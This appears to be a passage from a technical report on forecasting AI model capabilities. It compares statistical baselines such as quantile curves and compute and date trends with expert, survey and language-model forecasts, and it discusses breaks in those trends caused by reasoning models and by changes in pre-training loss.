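The researchers fitted this curve near the top of the data, whereas ordinary regression would put it through the middle. They did this by minimising a smoothed version of the *pinball loss*, which multiplies each model's distance from the curve by 0.98 if the model is above it and by 0.02 if it is below. One model 10 points above the curve adds as much to the loss as 49 models 10 points below it. The loss is lowest when about 2% of models are above the curve.

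The main data covered about 5,000 models from Hugging Face's leaderboards. For the backtest, the researchers divided the models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each, with the last ending in March 2025. The researchers fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. The table compares the curve's results with those of three alternatives, averaged over the six benchmarks.

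| Rule for the boundary | Calibration error in the next period | Pinball loss in the next period (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed score, ignoring compute | 3.60 points | 6.23 |
| A separate score for each range of compute | 2.81 points | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.41 points | 4.92 |
| S-shaped curve | 2.21 points | 4.93 |

The *calibration error* is the gap between 98% and the share of models that actually scored at or below the boundary. The 2.21 therefore refers to the share of models, not to an error in predicted scores. If 4.2% of models exceed the boundary instead of 2%, the calibration error is 2.2 percentage points, even though that is about twice as many models as intended.

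Calibration alone is also a weak test. A useless rule that put the boundary at 100% for every model would have a calibration error of exactly 2 points, better than any rule in the table. Its pinball loss would be high, though, because the boundary would be far above almost every model. If models averaged 40%, its loss would be about 12 on the table's scale. By pinball loss, the S-shaped curve is 21% better than ignoring compute, a moderate gain.

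On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the calibration error stayed within 2 points from each period to the next. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. "Stable" here refers only to changes over a few months. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that over the whole data set, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks. Some of that rise may come from training small models on more data, since the analysis held size constant rather than compute.

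### Why the boundary is easier to predict than one model

One developer's good or bad luck hardly changes the boundary, which depends on hundreds of models, but a single model's score depends on everything its developer did after pre-training, including mistakes. Six models in the data from Pimpale and colleagues used between 7 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, yet scored from 24% to 45% on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues put the boundary at 56% for 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slightly more compute. Knowing the exact boundary would not have been enough to predict how far below it any of the six would score.

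The highest score at each level of compute would be a much less stable target than the 98th percentile. It tends to rise simply because more people try, and one suspicious result can determine it. A model named Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possible causes of such results.

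The backtest left out any new model whose compute was outside the previous period's range, so it never tested extrapolation to larger training runs, which is a serious limitation for forecasts of frontier models. Among base models that appear at least ten times in the leaderboard data, the largest training runs used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One estimate of Grok 4.7's training compute is more than twice that, and the other is about 70 times that.

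The researchers also checked the boundary against about 2,400 further open models released up to March 2026. The boundary stayed above nearly all the best scores, except on MATH Level 5. This is encouraging, although a boundary that was much too high would also pass this test. They then fitted curves to Epoch AI's smaller set of results, which includes many closed models. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but two mathematics benchmarks showed no such pattern.

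### A newer backtest that uses some test scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran a backtest on 27 more recent models, including closed ones, released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

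The improvement is partly an artefact, because the calculation counts every revealed score as an error of zero. For a model with 21 scores, ten of them revealed, the median error would be the smallest of the eleven real errors. This hardly affects the median of 9.2 for one known score, which would correspond to an RMSE of about 14 points if the errors followed a bell curve. A forecaster with only metadata and no test scores would probably make errors at least that large on individual benchmarks.

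### A checklist for published backtests

1. Did the forecaster have only information from before the cut-off? This covers compute estimates, index values and the choice of method. It is especially hard to ensure when the forecaster is itself a language model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing scores and got a median error of 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks, but 4.7 with the names hidden. It may have remembered some of the answers.

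2. Are close relatives of the test models in the fitting data? If so, the test may measure how alike the versions of one base model are.

3. Do the test models include any like the one to be forecast? A backtest on open models of moderate size is weak evidence about a closed model trained with ten times the compute.

4. How many separate results does the error figure depend on? Six benchmarks for one model are not six independent tests, because a model that beats its forecast on one will often beat it on the others.

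5. How far ahead were the forecasts? Errors over two months may be much smaller than errors over a year.

6. What kind of error is it? An RMSE is about one and a half times the median error if the errors follow a bell curve, and more if there are a few very large misses.

7. Did the prediction intervals contain the stated share of results?

8. Does the method beat both "no change" and "continue the trend" on the same models? For Grok 4.7, "no change" would be the score of xAI's previous model, and "continue the trend" would extend a line through its last few. If a method with compute, developer and architecture can't beat these, a forecaster is better off with the simple rule.

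## Comparing the baseline with expert forecasts

The backtests so far compared statistical methods only with one another. An official could instead ask someone who follows the field what Grok 4.7 will be able to do. Psychologists have been comparing statistical predictions with expert judgment since the 1950s, in areas with far more past cases than AI has.

### Rules and experts in other fields

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the experts in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, found a similar pattern across 136 studies. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending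 on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, though a rule usually costs less to apply.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a very crude rule can predict better than human judges. In one example, judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A regression fitted to some of the students and tested on others reached 0.57. Putting the ten facts on a common scale and adding them up reached 0.60. With few past cases, fitted weights partly reflect noise, so equal weights can do as well if each has the right sign.

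A forecaster with data on only eight or ten frontier models could copy this by putting release date and the logarithm of compute on a common scale, adding them, and fitting a single slope to the sum.

Rules tend to predict better than experts when there are many past cases with known outcomes and the new cases resemble them. A rule also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, which people often fail to do.

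AI models meet these conditions only in part. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers 264 models, which is plenty for a simple rule, but very few of them set a record when they appeared. The relationships between the predictors and capability also change, as they did when developers began training models to reason. A forecast of the next frontier model nearly always goes beyond the data, whereas a hospital's rule predicts outcomes for patients much like the hospital's earlier ones. The direction of each effect is at least fairly safe to assume, since more compute and a later date usually mean a more capable model.

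In many of the older studies, the experts and the baseline worked from the same facts. Experts on AI may have information that the baseline lacks, such as a leaked test result or a report of trouble in training, so an expert who beats the baseline may have better judgment or just more information.

### Three benchmarks at the end of 2025

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best benchmark results in January 2026 by predicting Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. The website AI Digest opened a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast results on some of the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes.

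Two of the benchmarks have not appeared earlier in this report. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. A model that beats the expert can score above 1.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Baseline | Survey median | Outcome | Baseline residual | Survey residual |
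|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −6.1 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% | +16 | +20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% | none | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | none | 40% | 40.7% | none | +0.7 |

The baseline was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. Dividing the RE-Bench errors by 1.67, which Pimpale and colleagues used as the highest possible score, makes them comparable with the others and gives an error of 24 points for the baseline and 2 for the survey. Over the three benchmarks, the average error was 15.4 points for the baseline and 9.6 for the survey. The difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of 8.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

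That difference depends entirely on RE-Bench, where the two forecasts had different targets. For the other two benchmarks, the table shows the researchers' "high-elicitation" forecasts, which included the best publicly reported results. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, and METR had not tried hard to get the best performance from those models. The researchers warned that 0.73 might be too low. Survey respondents, by contrast, were forecasting the best score anyone would report.

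The other two benchmarks give a rough idea of how much this matters. With their own plain scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, 33 and 11 points below their high-elicitation forecasts. Equivalent gaps on RE-Bench would have raised the forecast from 0.73 to between 0.91 and 1.28. The actual result, 1.13, falls in that range, so the baseline's largest error may have come mostly from its data on elicitation.

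The outcome is also slightly uncertain, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

SWE-bench Verified is a weaker test of forecasting than Cybench. OpenAI's o3 raised the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 71.7% at about the time the survey opened. A forecast that the record would stay at 71.7% would have been off by 9.2 points, only slightly more than the baseline and the survey were. On Cybench, a forecast of no change would have been off by 47 points, far more than either the baseline or the survey.

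Pimpale and colleagues also gave 95% intervals for when models would reach certain scores. Their best guess was that RE-Bench scores would reach 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed 1 about a year ahead of the best guess but inside the interval. This is only weak support for the method, since an interval of nearly eight years would have contained almost any plausible date.

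### What the survey respondents got wrong

The respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey therefore sampled well-informed enthusiasts, some of them very good forecasters.

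Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, even in a year of rapid progress. They were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common mistakes in the explanations. Some respondents described the benchmark as hard and did not extend its existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might look dangerous and attract scrutiny. A forecast lowered for the second reason predicts what companies will report rather than what their models can do, so it could badly mislead an official deciding whether to book hacking tests.

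Respondents gave better reasons for their SWE-bench forecasts, even though those forecasts were too high. They pointed out that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that developers work hard on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81%. Flawed questions probably don't explain it, since other analyses estimate that 5–10% of the questions have errors, and the models in Epoch AI's own runs have together solved 87% of the problems.

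Some individual forecasts were careless. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the theoretical limits the survey listed for the seven tasks. Others reasoned from an outdated SWE-bench record of 55%, because the organisers didn't update the figures until several weeks after opening the survey. Taking the median reduces the effect of many such errors, which is one reason to prefer a pooled forecast to one person's.

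The same respondents were accurate on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their record on OpenAI's official risk levels was mixed. AI Digest has run another survey for 2026, introduced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but it can't be fully scored until the year ends.

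### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters had a worse record on AI before 2025. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in the first year of one forecasting project, actual scores on MATH (competition problems) and MMLU fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predicted ranges. Experts, including the author, had also expected slower progress.

A larger test came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

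| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because they all depend on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

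Across the 38 questions resolved so far, including many on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a forecast of "no change" or a continuation of the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median was more accurate than "no change", but it did not beat the trend.

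This result supports simple rules, but it doesn't apply directly to AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" works very well for whether a country will use a nuclear weapon this year, but it would have been badly wrong for the best MATH score between 2022 and 2025, which rose quickly.

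Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. On elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), a question about QuALITY on the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7. This question covered only the hard subset of the data and used an SAT-style score, whereas forecasts were too low on the other QuALITY question. The exact wording of a question can matter as much as the forecaster's general view of AI.

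### Experts in 2025 and 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters for predictions. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, matching the forecast for 2030.

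The size of this miss is uncertain because the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the article pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the previous leaders had solved one. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, and a 95% interval for a model that solves five of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was still too low, but this benchmark would have been hard for a baseline to predict as well.

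In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's time horizon, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The best model's horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This was most of the predicted gain, with more than seven months left in the year.

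A trend line would have given almost the same answer as the experts. Time horizons at the 50% success rate doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, then over the 8.4 months from 20 April to the end of December it grows to:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

Either the experts were extending the long-run trend themselves, or their other reasons cancelled out.

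In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, describes a forecast from 14 January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. The forecast gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor, and by 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

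The adjustment was in the right direction but apparently too small. However, the evidence was noisy. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the model's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) noted in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Judging experts by these measurements will therefore become more difficult, even with more results.

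### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also make the forecast. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, they wrote a description of the test and how it was run that left out the benchmark's name and all the results. They then asked language models to predict the score.

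On results published in 2025, GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. The researchers also gave a small part of the task to seven PhD students, who made 20 predictions each. The students missed by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same questions, and GPT-5 did better than the students. GPT-5's error was about the same on papers published after its training data ended, so its accuracy probably didn't come only from memorized answers.

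Park and colleagues kept the tested models fixed and varied the benchmark, while an official usually knows the benchmark and wants to predict how an untested model will score on it. Based on these results, language models may be useful for forecasting when a benchmark is so new that it has no past scores. For established benchmarks, an error of almost 15 points is large, and a baseline will normally do better.

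Language models are less impressive at predicting whether and when progress will happen. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Given four possible technical routes to an advance, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

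All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Some of this error comes from the test's design, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even an unbiased forecaster would tend to predict dates that are too late for events chosen this way.

Language models are now close to skilled human forecasters on general questions about politics, business and science. In early 2026, professional forecasters still finished ahead of 173 automated forecasters on 297 questions, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval spring results*. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a wider review, reports that such systems are more accurate than the general public and close in accuracy to Metaculus's community forecast.

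The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this comparison is uneven. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Developers can also enter many systems, and one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections are reasonable and apply equally to comparing experts with a baseline.

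### A fair comparison

None of these tests answers the official's question, because nearly all of them concern the best model at a future date, and hardly any of the forecasters had to predict the result of a particular unreleased model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

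A fair test would use every model that the leading developers announce over a year or two. On the day of each announcement, the organisers would record the baseline's forecast of the model's ECI and ask the experts for theirs, specifying the edition of the index and the reasoning setting. They would randomly split the experts into two groups, one that sees only the baseline's input metadata and one that can use any public information. The difference in accuracy between the baseline and the first group would measure the value of judgment, and the difference between the two groups would measure the value of the extra information.

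Everyone would give a range as well as a central forecast. The *interval score* is a good way to compare ranges, because it rewards narrow ones but penalises those that miss. For an 80% range, the score is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. (For other ranges, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside, here 2/0.2.)

Suppose the baseline gives a range of 145 to 157 for a model's ECI, and an expert gives 150 to 156.

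| Measured ECI | Baseline's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | 12 | 6 |
| 159 | 12 + 10 × 2 = 32 | 6 + 10 × 3 = 36 |

If the result is 153, the expert scores better than the baseline because the narrower range was justified. If it is 159, both ranges are too low, and the expert scores worse because the penalty for overconfidence outweighs the benefit of a narrower range.

Such a test would need many models. If experts miss by one ECI point less than the baseline on average, and the gap between the two misses typically varies by three points from model to model, the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

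(2.8 × 3 / 1)² ≈ 71

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. Models from one family tend to beat or miss their forecasts together, so the number needed would be higher. Three benchmarks are too few to establish whether the baseline or the experts forecast better.

### Combining the two

Averaging the baseline and the expert forecast is the obvious compromise. If both have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

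typical error of the average = σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. On all three benchmarks for 2025, the baseline and the survey missed in the same direction, so their average would have been worse than the better forecast each time. Misses in the same direction are likely to be common, because experts often extend the same trends that the baseline does.

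It is usually better to start from the baseline and change it only for a stated reason. In Meehl's best-known example, a rule predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the rule. However, people find such exceptions too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who could overrule a statistical prediction usually did worse than if they had always followed it.

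Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* compared 527 entries with that price and found that 437 were significantly less accurate, so most of these forecasters would have done better to copy the price.

A good reason to depart from the baseline is a specific fact that its data don't already reflect. Musk's promise that Grok 4.7 would be better in every way is a poor reason, because developers say this about most new models, including those in the data. The argument about the S-curve in SWE-bench scores would also be a poor reason to change the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, because their method already fits an S-curve. The apparent fault in Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning is a much better reason. The official could not have known about it in July, but could have lowered the forecast, or at least widened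 its range, in September.

The expert should also say how large the change is, in ECI points or as a multiple of compute. Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning techniques are equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute is a good example, because a forecaster can add it to the equation and later check whether it improved the forecast.

After enough forecasts, the record will show how much weight such changes deserve. If a is the change that the expert proposed for each past model and r is the baseline's residual, the multiplier that would have worked best is:

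k = Σ(a × r) / Σ(a²)

A k of 1 means that the expert's changes were the right size on average. A k of 0.5 means that they were twice as large as they should have been, and a negative k means that they made the forecast worse.

The three benchmarks for 2025 can serve as a test if we treat the gap between the survey and the baseline as the proposed change. With RE-Bench on the 1.67-point scale, k is 0.9, which suggests accepting the changes almost in full. Without RE-Bench, k is negative, because the survey was above the baseline on SWE-bench Verified and the result was below it, while on Cybench the reverse was true. The answer therefore depends on RE-Bench, whose baseline is doubtful. Until there is a longer record, the official should probably keep changes small unless the reason for a larger one is obvious, and write down both the original and the changed forecast so that someone can score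 them later.

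## Recognising when past patterns no longer hold

An expert who overrules a baseline usually has a reason that concerns one model, such as a fault in its training. But sometimes a large part of the industry changes how it makes models, and then the baseline is wrong about all the new ones at once. The residual of each new model then has two parts:

residual = S + e

S is a shift that all the new models share, and e is particular to one model. A prediction interval built from past residuals reflects only the typical size of e. It treats S as zero because the regression line runs through the middle of the older models.

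Suppose e, the error specific to each model, has a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, which gives a 90% range of 4.9 points either way. If a change in training methods adds 5 points to every new model, only about half of them will fall within that range, and nearly all the others will score above it. Averaging the errors over many models reduces the effect of e but not of S, the shift the models share.

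### The arrival of reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. Epoch AI has since fitted separate lines to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set a record on release. This table compares the first seven reasoning models in Epoch AI's data with the non-reasoning line.

| Model | Release | Non-reasoning line | Measured ECI | Residual |
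|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 136.6 | +4.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 135.8 | +3.2 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 134.3 | 142.7 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 134.9 | 139.7 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 134.9 | 136.2 | +1.3 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 135.1 | 141.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 135.5 | 141.8 | +6.3 |

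All seven are above the line, by 4.9 points on average, even though an ordinary release should usually fall below a line drawn through record-setters. Three of them (o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are also above the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, where only one model in twenty should be. Five non-reasoning models that set records for their type in the same months averaged only 0.9 points above the line. These five were among the models used to fit the line, so they were bound to be fairly close to it, but the contrast suggests that the new training caused the shift rather than the date.

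The reasoning models brought a jump and a faster pace. On 12 September 2024 the two lines were already 4.7 points apart. The reasoning line then rose by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by only 6, or 14.2 and 6.4 before rounding. After t years, someone still using the old line would therefore be too low by about:

4.7 + 7.8 × t

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150, 11.6 points above the 138.4 that the old line would have predicted. At the old pace, those extra 11.6 points would have taken almost two years.

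To test this failure, Ho and colleagues drew a line through the frontier models available at the start of September 2024. They chose the worst possible date, just before reasoning models appeared. The line underestimated the following year's progress, though they call the shortfall slight. Every model that raised the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model.

Even in hindsight, the break is hard to date. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval ends before the first reasoning model came out. This may be because the method forced the two trend lines to meet at the break, so it couldn't fit a jump and had to start the steeper line earlier. Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, but anything from 1.3 to 3.1 was plausible.

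The shift also varied by subject. Epoch AI compared four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which lean heavily on mathematics and programming. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The full shift may not apply to skills that computers can't easily check.

### Why training compute became a weaker guide

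Ho and colleagues describe the link between capability and training compute with one equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability on the original scale, where one unit is about 23.8 ECI points, and F is training compute. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 9 ECI points.

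A baseline can account for a steady rise in b, but reinforcement learning made b rise suddenly. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the DeepSeek-V3 base model, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra training raised total compute from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the equation, that should have added 0.7 ECI points, but the actual gain was 6.6.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to estimate. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that this stage used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pre-training, which alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of almost two.

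Letting a model reason for longer improves its results without more training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gained 3 ECI points when Epoch AI did this. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped distilled models from this analysis.

These effects can outweigh large differences in compute. OpenAI's o4-mini has an ECI of 146.4, and Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 used at least six times as much, by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, but scores 137.6.

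### Breaks at a single developer

The frontier line can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no change in trend that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

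Epoch AI's scores fit this reasonably well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 14 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Over the next six and a half months, up to Claude Fable 5, it rose at a rate of 23 points a year. But this comparison covers only a few models, and part of Fable 5's gain may come from its size.

xAI has moved the other way. Grok 4 was 2 points below the frontier line when it came out in July 2025, Grok 4.20 was 5.5 below in February 2026, and Grok 4.5 was 9.2 below in July. A baseline with a fixed xAI effect, fitted to models up to Grok 4, would have been much too high for the models that followed. The official forecasting Grok 4.7 on 28 July would have done better to start from Grok 4.5's score of 153.9 than from the frontier. Grok 4.6, which appeared two weeks later, scored 156.2.

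### Loss and capability in 2026

The reasoning line matched the data well up to the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, half a point above the line. By mid-August the line had risen to 164.5, but no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten that record.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places on the index, according to Epoch AI. The line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. To convert the distance from the line into time, a forecaster can divide it by the yearly pace:

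months early = 12 × (score − 168.0) / 14.2

A hypothetical model scoring 174 on that date would be five months early but still just inside the range. A cruder line, which starts at o1-mini's score and rises 14 points a year, gives 167 for that date, so the same model would be six months early.

Before calling such a gap an acceleration, the forecaster should rule out a change in the index's scale. Epoch AI drew its trend line using scores from 1 September and changed the index's statistical method on 4 November. The new method could stretch the scale above 150, even though Epoch AI still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

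The forecaster can check for stretching by comparing the scores of models that appear in both editions. For example, five models scored above GPT-5 in the December 2025 data. By the September 2026 edition, their scores had changed by between −1.2 and +1.3 points, with an average change of −0.3, so there was no sign of stretching between those two editions. The forecaster should repeat this comparison across the November change, or refit the line using only the new scores.

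The clearest break in 2026 was in *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token before post-training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes loss as a shared measure for AI developers. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training.

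In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls further in nine months than it would in four years at the old one.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's models gained 27 ECI points. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but their ECI scores are 21 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

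Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the ECI did not, possibly because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Capability tests let models reason at length before they answer, whereas loss measures one prediction at a time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to METR, which proposed it in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

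The break in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss is partly catching up and should slow down. Mowshowitz also questions the measurement because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for the change, and because the sample of code is small. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

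This evidence justifies a wider range for an ECI forecast, especially upwards, but it is too weak to support moving the central prediction to a steeper line, because the index itself had not broken from its trend.

### One year ahead

A forecast for next year depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of this vary widely. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

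e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

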